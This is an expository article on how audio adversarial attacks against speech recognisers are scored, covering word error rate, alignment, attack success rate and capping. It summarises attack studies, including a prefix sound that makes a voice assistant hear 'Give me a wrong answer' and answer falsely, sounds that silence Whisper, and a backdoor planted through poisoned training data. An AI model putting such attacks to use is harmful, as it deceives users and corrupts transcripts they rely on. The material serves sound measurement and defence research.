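# Word error rate and attack success rate as measures of audio adversarial attacks

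## How word error rate is computed and what audio attacks aim at

An audio adversarial attack changes a sound recording so that a speech recogniser writes down the wrong words, usually while a human listener still hears the right ones. Researchers report the results mainly as two numbers. Word error rate is the number of mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words in the transcript it should match. Success rate is the share of attack attempts that did what the attacker wanted. Word error rate depends on which transcript the scorer compares against, and success rate depends on what the scorer counts as a success.

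### Perturbations and targets

A speech recogniser converts a recorded waveform into a transcript, and even good recognisers make mistakes without an attack. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), lists rough error rates for 2023 and 2024 of 1.4 percent on the cleaner part of LibriSpeech, 5.8 percent on telephone calls between strangers, and 25.5 percent on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. LibriSpeech is a collection of read audiobooks from which many attack studies take their recordings. An attack that raises the error rate to 30 percent therefore adds about 29 percentage points on the cleaner LibriSpeech recordings but only about 5 on the dinner parties.

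Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, write the recogniser as a function $f$ that turns clean audio $x$ into a transcript $y = f(x)$. The attacker looks for an added sound, the perturbation $\delta$, such that $f(x + \delta) = \hat{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ differs from $y$. The size of $\delta$ must be limited, since anyone can spoil a transcript by drowning out the speaker. Authors often state the size as a signal-to-noise ratio, the energy of the original recording relative to that of the perturbation, in decibels, so a higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. At 20 decibels, the level used in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), the perturbation carries one hundredth of the energy of the speech.

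Some attacks do not alter the speech. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) describes an attack that plays a sound of about one second before the speaker begins, and the same sound works on speech the attacker has never heard. The scoring is the same because it depends only on the text the speech recognizer outputs.

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the recogniser produce a sentence chosen in advance, called the target transcript. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, give the example of a patient who asks for medical help while the recogniser outputs that all is well. In an untargeted attack, any wrong transcript will do, which is enough for someone who wants to hide speech from software that processes transcripts. *TransferBreaker* (2026) gives content moderation, keyword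 search and audit logging as examples.

Liu and colleagues call targeted attacks strictly stronger, and the reason is simple. As long as the target differs from what the speaker said, an attack that produces the target has also made the transcript wrong, so every targeted success is an untargeted success as well. The reverse does not hold. *TransferBreaker* draws the matching conclusion for defenders: a guarantee that the recogniser keeps its correct output under every permitted perturbation would rule out targeted attacks too. (The paper offers no such guarantee, and it tests untargeted attacks only.)

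The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) used 1,000 recordings and 1,000 target sentences, and paired each recording with a target about as long as its original sentence, on the grounds that making a ten-word clip yield twenty words is unrealistic and too difficult. The experiment was therefore designed to give the attack a fair chance.

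### Counting the errors

Word error rate compares an output transcript with a reference transcript, the text that the scorer treats as correct:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of substitutions (reference words that the recogniser replaced with another word), $D$ is the number of deletions (reference words missing from the output), $I$ is the number of insertions (output words with no counterpart in the reference), and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. Most authors give the rate as a percentage. It can exceed 100 percent because insertions add to the error count but not to $N$.

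If the reference is "open the front door" and the recogniser outputs "open a front door now", it has made one substitution ("a" for "the") and one insertion ("now"). Two errors over four reference words give a word error rate of 50 percent.

To count errors, a program first aligns the two texts, pairing each word with a word on the other side or with a gap. If it compared words by position instead, one extra word at the start would push every later word out of place and make the whole sentence look wrong. Many alignments are possible, and word error rate uses the one with the fewest errors. Treating the change from "the" to "a" as a deletion followed by an insertion, instead of one substitution, would bring the total to three errors and the rate to 75 percent. The minimum number of errors is the Levenshtein distance between the two texts, named after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein,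 who introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes.

Nobody has to list all the alignments to find the cheapest. Let $d_{i,j}$ be the smallest number of errors between the first $i$ words of the reference and the first $j$ words of the output. If one side is empty the answer is immediate: $d_{i,0} = i$, since all $i$ reference words are missing, and $d_{0,j} = j$, since all $j$ output words are extra. For everything else,

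$$d_{i,j} = \min \begin{cases} d_{i-1,j} + 1 & \text{(deletion)} \\ d_{i,j-1} + 1 & \text{(insertion)} \\ d_{i-1,j-1} + c_{i,j} & \text{(match or substitution)} \end{cases}$$

where $c_{i,j}$ is 0 if reference word $i$ and output word $j$ are the same and 1 if they differ. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki prove the rule by asking what the last step of a cheapest alignment can be. It must be one of these cases, and whatever comes before it must itself be as cheap as possible, or one could improve the whole.

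For the example, the reference runs down the side and the output along the top:

| | (nothing) | open | a | front | door | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| open | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| the | 2 | 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| front | 3 | 2 | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| door | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** | **2** |

In the cell where "the" meets "a", the steps from above and from the left each give 1 + 1 = 2. The diagonal step gives 0 + 1 = 1, with 1 added because the words differ. The smallest value, 1, goes in the cell. The bottom right cell holds the result for the full sentences, which is 2. Tracing the steps that produced it (in bold) back from that cell identifies the individual errors. The horizontal step from "now" to "door" is an insertion. The diagonal steps through "door", "front" and "open" add no errors, and the one through "the" and "a" is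 the substitution.

Only one path leads to the 2 in this table. Often there are several, and they can divide the same total differently among substitutions, deletions and insertions. *A Text-to-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems* (Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the reference "some things are worth noting" and the output "something worth nothing period". Eleven alignments reach the minimum of five errors, which gives a word error rate of 100 percent. Five of them have four substitutions and a deletion, with no words matched. The other six match "worth" with "worth" and have two substitutions, two deletions and an insertion. If a paper reports that its attack works mainly by deleting words, that result depends partly on how its software breaks ties between alignments.

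The software can occasionally change the total error count as well. Jurafsky and Martin describe a program called sclite as the standard tool for computing word error rates. According to NIST, the US standards agency that distributes it, sclite gives an insertion or a deletion a weight of 3 and a substitution a weight of 4 when it aligns the words. Suppose the reference is "we can leave after lunch" and the output is "after lunch they went home". With equal weights, the alignment with the lowest total weight pairs the words in order and has five substitutions. With sclite's weights, those five substitutions total 20, while deleting "we can leave", matching "after lunch" and inserting "they went home" totals 18. So sclite would use the second alignment, which has six errors.

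How much this matters in practice is unclear. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) ran their own scoring library and the popular JiWER library on 691,648 transcriptions in 52 languages. Without text clean-up, both gave a mean word error rate of 35.2 percent. That is reassuring, but the comparison did not include sclite, and the audio was ordinary speech. Problems seem more likely with attacked audio, because the output may share few words with the reference, and those words may appear in unexpected positions.

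Whether an extra word counts as an insertion or a deletion depends on the direction of the edits. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that also process video and text, counts the edits that turn the output into the reference. Read literally, that makes the extra "now" a deletion, because one has to delete it to get the reference. The total number of errors is the same in either direction.

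Character error rate is the same calculation on characters instead of words. It suits languages that do not separate words with spaces, so *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) scores its attacks by word error rate in English and character error rate in Chinese.

All of these counts treat every word alike. In a command to open a door, mistaking "open" for "close" counts the same as mistaking "the" for "a", although only the first mistake changes what the command does. According to Jurafsky and Martin, researchers generally agree that important words should ideally get more weight, but they have not found a weighting that works for every application.

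### One formula, two references

In ordinary speech recognition, the reference for word error rate is the true transcript, the words actually spoken. An attack study can also use the target transcript, the sentence the attacker wants the recogniser to write. A high rate against the true transcript means that the attack did damage, while a low rate against the target transcript means that the attack worked. A rate of zero against the target transcript means that the recogniser wrote exactly the attacker's sentence.

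An example from Pizarro and colleagues, whose recogniser knows only spoken digits, makes this concrete. The speaker says "five seven" and the attacker wants "eight six five". Without a defence, the recogniser writes what the attacker wants. After the researchers filter the attacked recording to remove its fast-changing components, the recogniser writes "five five". Scoring each output against both references gives:

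| Output transcript | Error rate against "five seven" (true) | Error rate against "eight six five" (target) |
|---|---|---|
| five seven (clean audio) | 0% | 100% |
| eight six five (attack) | 150% | 0% |
| five five (attack, then filter) | 50% | 67% |

In the last row, the filter stopped the attacker from getting the chosen sentence, so the word error rate against the target is 67 percent. The recogniser still got one of the two spoken digits wrong, and its output, "five five", could satisfy an attacker who only wanted to spoil the transcript. A high rate against the target shows that a targeted attack failed, but not that the transcript is right. Neither column can be calculated from the other, because they compare the output with different texts and divide by different word counts, two for the true transcript and three for the target.

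Pizarro and colleagues tested on 1,000 clean recordings and 1,000 attacked ones, scoring the clean ones against the true transcript and the attacked ones against the attacker's target. Their undefended recogniser had a word error rate of 0.79 percent on clean audio and 10.46 percent on attacked audio, so the attack got most of its words through. Their strongest defence, which combines two kinds of filtering, scored 2.21 percent and 94.14 percent. The 94.14 percent is the best result for the defender in the table, because it measures errors against the attacker's target, but a reader who misses the change of reference could take it to mean that the recogniser had failed. The defence also made nearly three times as many errors on clean audio.

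Intermediate values need more careful interpretation. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) defend recognisers by changing the number format the model computes in. They prepared 100 attacked recordings against a recogniser running in a 32-bit format, where the word error rate against the target was 0. When they ran the same recordings through the same recogniser in the 16-bit format BF16, the rate rose to 25.72 percent. The change of format clearly disturbed the attack, but much of the attacker's text survived, and whether it could still do harm depends on which words were left.

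Reporting both rates for the same attacked recordings avoids some of the guesswork. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) does this for targeted attacks, where success means a high rate against the true transcript and a low rate against the target. The attack it uses has no fixed limit on loudness, so with good settings it always produces the target sentence eventually, and the researchers use the two rates mainly to confirm that they ran it correctly. They judge a defence instead by the signal-to-noise ratio, which shows how loud a perturbation the attacker needed.

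The word error rate against the true transcript needs to be compared with the rate on clean audio, because some of the errors would occur without the attack. *SoundBreak* therefore reports both the rate on attacked audio and its change from clean audio. If the rate on attacked audio is 30 percent, the attack accounts for 28 percentage points when the clean rate is 2 percent, but only 4.5 when it is 25.5 percent.

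### Success rate and the two meanings of "ASR"

Word error rate measures how wrong a transcript is. Success rate sorts attempts into those that worked and those that did not:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that meet the criterion}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the criterion, so an author has to state it. The output "five five" is a failure if success means an exact match with the target, but a success if it means any error against the true transcript. Authors use criteria as strict as an exact match and as loose as a minimum rise in word error rate.

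*Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) defines success rate as the percentage of recordings that the recogniser transcribes without any error relative to the reference. A high rate on clean audio means that the recogniser is accurate, because the reference is the true transcript, but a high rate on attacked audio means that the attack is working, because the reference is the attacker's target.

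A single paper may need both measures. Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 93.4 percent for their targeted attack and a word error rate of 1.18 (118 percent) for their untargeted one. The higher number does not show that the untargeted attack is stronger, because success rate is a share of attempts and cannot exceed 100 percent, while word error rate is the number of errors per reference word.

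"ASR" stands for automatic speech recognition in speech research and attack success rate in security research, so the abbreviation can be confusing in papers on attacks against speech recognisers, which deal with both. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) avoid this by calling their measure "attack effectiveness rate" instead. They study backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training data so that a particular sound, here a typewriter click, later triggers a chosen output. For transcription, they count an attempt as effective only if the output exactly matches the attacker's phrase. With one of their audio encoders, 99.20 percent of attempts met this standard.

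The old name is still in use. *Hearing the Unspoken*, which appeared the following year, reports "ASR@τ", where ASR means attack success rate and τ is the smallest rise in word error rate that counts as a success.

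## Counting every error, and why the rate can pass 100 percent

The most direct way to score an attack is to apply the standard word error rate formula unchanged, even when the result is 150 or 200 percent. Readers can then compare the rate on attacked audio with the rate on clean audio, or with published rates for other recognisers, without converting anything. Another argument for this approach is that words the recogniser adds can do as much harm as words it misses, so they should count in full.

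Liu and colleagues give an example of that harm. They played their attack sound near a voice assistant while a user asked for the capital of the United States. The recogniser got the whole question right but put "Give me a wrong answer" in front of it, and the assistant replied that the capital was Albuquerque. The attack added five words to a seven-word question, so the word error rate is 71 percent, all from insertions. A score that ignored added words would be 0 percent, even though the attack worked.

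In a second demonstration, the attack added a sentence to a meeting transcript saying that next week's meeting was cancelled, and a note-taking program repeated this in its summary. The added sentence also has five words, so in a meeting of 1,000 words it would raise the rate by only half a percentage point, although it could do more damage than the Albuquerque answer. Added words should therefore count, but it is less clear that the damage grows with their number, as it would have to for a rate without a ceiling to reflect it.

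### How high the rate can go

The possible range depends only on the lengths of the two texts. Let $N$ be the number of words in the reference and $M$ the number in the output, and let $H$ be the number of reference words that the output has right. Every reference word is right, replaced or missing, and every output word is right, a replacement or extra:

$$N = H + S + D, \qquad M = H + S + I$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $M - N = I - D$. The total number of errors is at least $I + D$, which is at least $|I - D| = |M - N|$. If the output has eight more words than the reference, it has at least eight errors, even if every other word is correct.

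For the upper limit, pair the first word of the output with the first word of the reference, the second with the second, and so on until the shorter text runs out. Each pair adds at most one error, and each leftover word adds exactly one. That makes at most as many errors as the longer text has words. The best alignment cannot be worse than this one, so

$$\frac{|M - N|}{N} \;\le\; \text{WER} \;\le\; \max\left(1, \frac{M}{N}\right)$$

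The rate can therefore pass 100 percent only if the output is longer than the reference, and it must do so once the output is more than twice as long. In between, it depends on how many words match. The exact condition comes from subtracting $N = H + S + D$ from the number of errors and dividing by $N$:

$$\text{WER} - 1 = \frac{I - H}{N}$$

The rate passes 100 percent exactly when the output has more insertions than correct words. Substitutions and deletions alone cannot raise it above 100 percent, because each uses up one of the $N$ reference words. The captions in *TransferBreaker* attribute rates above 100 percent to "insertion/deletion errors", which is right about insertions but wrong about deletions, since an attack that only deletes words can reach at most 100 percent.

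The upper limit applies when the alignment gives all errors equal weight. With the weights used by the scoring program sclite, the earlier example of five output words against five reference words had six errors, or 120 percent, even though the output was no longer than the reference. The lower limit and the formula for the excess hold for any alignment. In the example, three insertions minus two correct words gives an excess of one error over the five reference words.

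Here are three possible outputs for the spoken command "open the front door":

| Output transcript | Words | S | D | I | Word error rate | Possible range at this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| we sold his bicycle | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0–100% |
| please do not open the front door until the guests have left | 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 200% | 200–300% |

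The last output contains every word of the command in the right order, but its error rate is twice that of silence. A defender of the unlimited rate could call this fair because the added words reverse the command's meaning, but harmless additions also raise the rate. The output "please open the front door for the guests" contains the whole command and has four insertions, so it scores 100 percent, the same as silence, although a lock that obeyed it would open the door as the speaker wanted.

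Which result is better also depends on the attacker's purpose. An empty output would suit someone who wants to hide speech from a keyword search, but the twelve-word output would be useless to them because a search for "front door" would still find it. The unlimited rate ranks these two results in the wrong order for that attacker.

### Original speech beside the attacker's sentence

When the reference is the target transcript, the extra words are often ones the speaker actually said. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a recogniser built with Kaldi, an open-source toolkit. The attack hides target sentences in recordings of speech and music, using a model of human hearing to keep the perturbation hard to notice. The paper attributes its rates above 100 percent to the fact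 that the recogniser may transcribe the original text instead of the target or in addition to it.

In one of their recordings, the speaker reads a 21-word sentence about the cost of a Disney project, and the target is the eight-word sentence "I am a space invader coming for you". If the attack has no effect and the recogniser transcribes the speaker perfectly, the output is more than twice as long as the target, so the rate must exceed 100 percent. The two sentences share only the word "for", and matching it does not reduce the number of errors. The total is 21 errors over eight words, or 262.5 percent.

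Suppose the recogniser writes the attacker's whole sentence followed by the speaker's. All eight target words are correct and the other 21 are insertions, so the rate is again 262.5 percent. An output that contains the attacker's full command therefore gets the same score as a complete failure.

Schönherr and colleagues measured how the rate changed as they tightened the limit on audibility. They ran 500 optimisation steps on each of 72 speech recordings, all with the same target sentence. The average rate against the target was 2.14 percent without a limit, 92.69 percent when the perturbation could exceed the estimated threshold of hearing by 10 decibels, and 138.21 percent when it could not exceed the threshold at all. Doubling the number of steps in the strictest case lowered the rate only to 128.93 percent.

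Under the same strict limit, music gave 77.08 percent after 500 steps and 77.60 percent after 1,000. This fits the explanation, since music without speech has no original sentence for the recogniser to transcribe. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of missing speech, because the researchers also found perturbations easier to hide in music.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the attack can succeed under the strictest limit, despite the 138 percent error rate. The researchers drew 100 random pairs of a recording and a target sentence, replacing any recording that was too short for its target. They checked the transcript every 100 steps and stopped when it matched the target exactly, or after 5,000 steps. They did this separately for speech and music and for three audibility limits. Between 2 and 9 of every 100 attempts failed, so even under the strictest limit,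 at least 91 of 100 eventually produced the attacker's sentence word for word.

The two experiments differ in more than the number of steps. The first used one target for every recording, whether or not it fitted well, while the second changed the pairs and excluded the hardest ones. But the results do not contradict each other, because a rate of 128.93 percent is compatible with many successes. If half the recordings in a test gave the exact target and the other half gave the same transcript as untouched speech, at 262.5 percent, the average would be 131 percent (a later section covers averaging).

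The paper also describes a case where the attacker wants a rate above 100 percent. The researchers asked 22 people to write down what they heard. Measured against the words actually spoken, the listeners' average error rate was 12.59 percent on the original recordings and 12.61 percent on the attacked ones. Their error rate against the hidden sentences was far above 100 percent, and the few words they got right were common ones, such as "is" and "the", that also occurred in the original speech. The listeners had heard only the speaker, as the attacker intended. If a recogniser had the same error rate against the hidden sentences, the attack would have failed.

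### Loops and invented text

When the output is scored against the true transcript, the surplus must have another source, which depends on how the recogniser produces text. Whisper, OpenAI's openly available family of recognisers, generates a transcript one piece at a time. It predicts each piece from the sound and the text so far, and stops when it produces an end-of-transcript marker. This procedure does not closely tie the number of words to the length of the speech.

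The appendix on error types in *TransferBreaker* describes two failures under attack that can add many words to the transcript. If the perturbation corrupts the recogniser's internal representation of the sound, the words already written can start to determine the next ones, and the recogniser repeats itself in a loop. Or it may write fluent text unrelated to the recording, based on what it learned about language in training.

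Four recognisers were attacked in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. For the publicly released versions, before any further training, the average word error rate under attack exceeded 100 percent in all twelve combinations of recogniser and language. For the medium-sized Whisper on Arabic, it rose from 38.4 percent on clean audio to 164.2 percent.

Their example of invented text, however, has a rate of exactly 100 percent, so it does not show how a rate can pass that figure. The Portuguese speaker says in ten words that the train reached the station ten minutes late. Whisper outputs seven words, which credit the subtitles to the Amara.org community and thank the audience for watching. No words match, so there are seven substitutions, three deletions and no insertions, or ten errors in ten words. Counting "Amara.org" as two words would give eight substitutions and two deletions, with the same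 total.

The appendix calls this kind of error particularly dangerous because the text reads well and gives no sign that anything went wrong. That seems right, and neither the unlimited rate nor any other count of errors measures how easy an error is to notice. An empty transcript also scores 100 percent and a loop scores far more, though anyone would notice either one.

Whisper writes such text without an attacker too. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran a large Whisper model on 301,317 recordings of noise, silence and other sounds without speech. It produced text for 40.3 percent of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you", about a tenth were "thanks for watching", and some were "subtitles by the amara org community". The researchers put this down largely to training on video transcripts.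 So the subtitle credit in the Portuguese example is an old habit of Whisper's, and the attack only had to make it lose track of the speech. (Word error rate could not have scored this experiment at all, because a recording without speech has a reference of zero words and the formula would divide by zero.)

Barański and colleagues also measured how many errors such additions cause when the recording contains speech. They took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both, sometimes overlapping the speech as well. In their final test, the average word error rate was 104.8 percent without overlap and 112.0 percent with it. After a program deleted repeated passages and known stock phrases from the transcripts, the rates fell to 17.1 and 21.1 percent.

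Deleting text cannot restore a missing word or correct a wrong one, so most of the errors must have been extra words, and much of the speech was still in the transcript. The program found loops or stock phrases in only about a fifth of the recordings, so those transcripts had roughly four extra words for every word spoken. This is good evidence that a rate above 100 percent can come from a minority of very long outputs that still contain the original words.

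A high word error rate on attacked audio is not by itself evidence of a clever attack. The added sounds in this experiment lasted up to 30 seconds, and nobody had designed them to fool the recogniser. In a related test without overlap, the researchers detected loops or stock phrases in only 0.3 percent of recordings with one-second additions, but in 44.5 percent with 30-second additions. A comparison with ordinary noise of the same length and loudness would help to separate the effect of an attack's design from the effect of adding sound.

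### Words broken into fragments

Other recognisers, including Meta's MMS-1B, divide the recording into very short frames, estimate a character for each, and merge the results into text. Earlier output does not influence later output, so they do not fall into the same kind of loop, and the number of frames limits the length of their output. Yet the highest rate in the *TransferBreaker* results is 171.0 percent, for MMS-1B on Portuguese.

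The appendix attributes this to broken words. In its Polish example, "zbiory byty obfite" becomes "z biory ble o bfte", five fragments for three words. None of the fragments matches a reference word, so three count as substitutions and two as insertions, and the word error rate is 167 percent. The character error rate is 33 percent, because turning one string into the other takes six single-character changes and the reference has 18 characters, including spaces. A misplaced space counts as one character error but can cause two word errors, a substitution and an insertion.

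According to the appendix, Whisper's errors are mainly insertions, while those of the frame-by-frame recognisers are mainly substitutions and deletions. The published totals do not support such a clear division. By the formula for the excess, MMS-1B's rate of 171.0 percent requires at least 71 insertions per 100 reference words, while Whisper's 164.2 percent on Arabic requires at least 64. The appendix may still be right about which errors are in the majority, but readers cannot check because it gives examples and no counts.

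The character error rates give some reason to doubt that loops were the main cause. In the same twelve combinations of recogniser and language, they range from 54.7 to 89.1 percent. A long loop adds characters about as fast as it adds words, so if a few very long loops had caused most of the excess, the character error rates would probably have passed 100 percent too. It seems more likely that many of the extra words were short, which fits broken words better than long loops, though repeated short words would have a similar effect.

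### When the rate is close to 100 percent

The average word error rate of 1.18 for the untargeted attack of Liu and colleagues combines very different results for the individual recognisers:

| Recogniser | Word error rate under the untargeted attack |
|---|---|
| Omnilingual, 300 million parameters | 1.81 |
| Omnilingual, 1 billion parameters | 1.51 |
| Whisper tiny | 1.00 |
| Whisper base | 1.00 |
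| Whisper small | 1.00 |
| Whisper medium | 1.02 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.03 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 1.01 |

Two models from Meta's Omnilingual family raise the average, while all six Whisper models are within four percentage points of 100 percent. The paper's claim that the attack drives the rate "well above 100%" is true only of the two Omnilingual models. (The eight values average 1.17. The reported 1.18 matches the average of five of these models in another comparison in the paper.)

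The attack clearly does serious damage to Whisper. An earlier version, designed to change the output words directly, reached a word error rate of only 7.5 percent on large-v3-turbo. The final version, designed to push the recogniser's internal representation of the sound as far as possible from its normal state, reached 101 percent. But a rate of 100 percent means only that there are as many insertions as correct words, so it does not show what kind of damage was done. If both numbers are zero, the transcript may be empty or consist of wrong words. Both can also be large, as in "please open the front door for the guests".

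Empty transcripts are a realistic possibility, because some attacks are designed to produce them. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe a 0.64-second sound that, when placed before speech, makes Whisper output its end marker immediately and write nothing. The same sound works on speech that wasn't used to create it. They tested eight Whisper models on LibriSpeech, with a separate sound for each, and between 97.8 and 99.7 percent of the transcripts were empty. A random sound of the same kind did not have this effect.

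An empty transcript has a word error rate of exactly 100 percent, so an attack that silenced Whisper every time would score 1.00. Liu and colleagues found a rate close to this with their untargeted attack, which also puts a short sound before the speech. This does not prove that their attack silences the recogniser, because they expect corrupted, truncated or inconsistent transcripts, all of which could also give a rate near 1.00.

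Raina and colleagues avoid the problem by instead reporting the share of empty transcripts and the average number of words in the output, which fell from nearly 18 without the attack to between 0.04 and 0.56 with it. Both measure the attacker's goal of suppressing the transcript, so the results can't be mistaken for a different kind of damage.

A later study, *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* by Wong and Shen (2025), reports output length and word error rate together, which makes it possible to see how little the second number adds. The authors attacked two small Whisper models with recordings of TED talks, using both an attack meant to silence the recogniser completely and one that only had to end the transcript early. The cases in which the attack met the model it was built for, and mostly silenced it, were:

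| Model and attack | Empty transcripts | Average output length | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| small, complete silencing | 94.8% | 7 | 1 |
| tiny, complete silencing | 80.4% | 22.4 | 1 |
| tiny, early ending | 97.9% | 2.3 | 0.999 |

Without an attack, the average length was about 123. The paper does not give the unit, but characters seem more likely than words, because Raina and colleagues count about 24 words per clip in a later release of the same collection. Whatever the unit, the lengths differ by a factor of almost ten, while the word error rates are nearly the same.

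The middle row is the strangest. About a fifth of the transcripts were not empty, and their average length must have been about 114, close to normal, to bring the overall average to 22.4. Empty transcripts have a word error rate of exactly 1, and the overall rate is also 1, so the others must average about 1 too. These long transcripts may have been wrong throughout, or they may have contained much of the speech along with a lot of added text, and the word error rate does not distinguish between the two.

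Complete silence scores at most 100 percent, so under the unlimited rate a perfect silencing attack ranks below any attack that makes the recogniser add enough words to pass 100 percent, even if that transcript contains everything the speaker said. Wong and Shen state that a higher word error rate means a stronger attack, but for the kind of attack they study, a rate above 100 percent would mean that the recogniser was writing text it should have left out.

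### Reporting the three kinds of error separately

The best way to address these difficulties while keeping the standard formula is to report the substitutions, deletions and insertions alongside the total. This takes no new experiment, since the scoring program already counts them. The three outputs for "open the front door" are then easy to tell apart, because one has four deletions, another has four substitutions and the third has eight insertions.

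Raina and colleagues separated the error rate into deletions, substitutions and insertions for the few recordings that their attack failed to silence completely. They wanted to know whether Whisper had written something unrelated or had just cut the transcript short, so they compared its output on the same speech with and without the attack. For the multilingual tiny model, the error rate was 88.38 percent, of which deletions made up 85.40 percentage points, substitutions 2.29 and insertions 0.36. Deletions made up at least 86 percent of the total for all eight models. This breakdown shows, as the total alone could not, that the attack mostly removed words rather than replacing them even when it failed to silence a recording completely.

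Research on ordinary speech recognition offers a useful model as well. Wright, Liberman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound*, tested recognisers on nearly ten hours of poetry readings and discussions. For Whisper, they give the total error rate, the part of it due to insertions, and the number of words that the recogniser added after the recording had ended:

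| Whisper model | Word error rate | Part due to insertions | Rate minus that part | Words added after the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 10.5% | 1.0 | 9.5% | 76 |
| large-v3 | 15.4% | 5.6 | 9.8% | 124 |
| large-v3-turbo | 11.2% | 2.9 | 8.3% | 1,601 |

Large-v3 has a much higher total error rate than its predecessor, large-v2, but almost all of the difference comes from text that the newer model inserted. Without insertions, the rates are 9.8 and 9.5 percent. Users might be able to suppress the inserted text. Wright and colleagues used two Whisper settings designed for this purpose and reduced the turbo model's error rate to 9.5 percent, including 1.3 points from insertions. With those settings, the model added no words after the end of the recording.

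The same breakdown would make attack and defence results easier to judge. With the defence in *TransferBreaker*, the average word error rate under attack is 27.8 percent, compared with 92.6 percent for the same recognisers after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of this large improvement of 64.8 points may come from recovering words that the speaker said, and some from removing fragments and invented text. The post-processing experiment of Barański and colleagues shows that such text can sometimes be removed simply by editing the finished transcript.

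Separate counts depend on how the software breaks ties between alignments, but insertions minus deletions always equals $M - N$, the difference in length between the two texts. An author who distrusts the separate counts can report the average lengths of the outputs and references, which requires no alignment. For the six Whisper models with rates near 1.00, output length alone would show whether the untargeted attack mostly left them with little or no output or made them transcribe something else.

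## Keeping the score between 0 and 100 percent

Some researchers use a score that cannot exceed 100 percent, however long the transcript is. The score can be read as a proportion, from 0 for a perfect transcript to 100 percent for a useless one, and a few very long transcripts cannot dominate the average. It also lets researchers report accuracy and output length separately, so readers can tell an attack that garbles the speech from one that makes the recogniser produce too much text.

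The case for limiting the score to 100 percent comes from ordinary speech recognition. Morris, Maier and Green (2004), in *From WER and RIL to MER and WIL*, describe word error rate as the work needed to turn the output back into the original text. That suits dictation, where somebody has to make the corrections. For most other uses, they argue, the amount of information that gets through matters more. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, quotes their example of two telephone systems, one that outputs one wrong word for every word spoken and another that outputs two. Their error rates are 100 and 200 percent, but neither conveys any information, so the difference is "simply misleading".

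The same reasoning applies to an attacker who wants to destroy a transcript, because once no correct words remain, adding more wrong ones does no further damage. The argument is weaker when the added words are harmful themselves, like the false notice that a meeting is cancelled, but the unlimited rate does not measure that harm well either.

There are several ways to limit the score, and they can disagree widely about the same transcript.

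### Capping and truncation

The simplest method is to count any word error rate above 100 percent as 100 percent. Capping the rates before averaging can give a different result from capping the average. If one recording has a rate of 20 percent and another 300 percent, capping each one first gives an average of 60 percent, while capping their average of 160 percent gives 100 percent.

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) describes a competition that capped each recording's word error rate at 100 percent to remove bias from unusually high rates. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, applied the same cap in tests with people whose illness or disability affects their speech. One of the models they tested, Audio Flamingo 3, sometimes described or commented on the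 recording when it wasn't instructed to transcribe, and its average error rate was 49.5 percent. With an instruction, the rate was about 16 percent. Because of the cap, a long description counts no more than a short transcript with every word wrong, so the 49.5 percent gives some idea of how much of the speech the model failed to transcribe.

Moure and colleagues also report the uncapped rate and the share of recordings above 100 percent, which is useful because capping loses information. *HALAS* (2026) is a collection of transcripts from modern recognisers in which people marked the text that the recogniser had invented. The word error rates of transcripts with and without invented text overlap so much that the rate can identify invented text only when it is extremely long, at around 200 percent and above. A cap at 100 percent removes these values. However, many of the high rates in the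 collection come from short recordings, where even a small failure can produce a high rate. If the speaker says one word and the recogniser adds two, the rate is already 200 percent.

Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, propose a milder rule that counts any unbroken run of more than four insertions as four. They argue that one word repeated 100 times hinders a reader less than 100 errors in different places. In the earlier example, the spoken command "open the front door" was transcribed as "please do not open the front door until the guests have left". The three extra words before the command still count as three errors, but the five after it count as four, so the score is 175 percent instead of 200. The rate can still pass 100 percent, but a single endless loop adds at most four errors. Sedukhin and Kostin acknowledge that the rule is less suitable for long invented passages that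 do not repeat, since these hinder understanding more.

Truncation removes the surplus before scoring. The scorer cuts the output to the length of the reference and calculates word error rate on what is left. If both texts then have the same number of words, the rate cannot pass 100 percent. The twelve-word output becomes "please do not open", which scores 100 percent. (Matching "open" would need three insertions and three deletions, so four substitutions are cheaper.)

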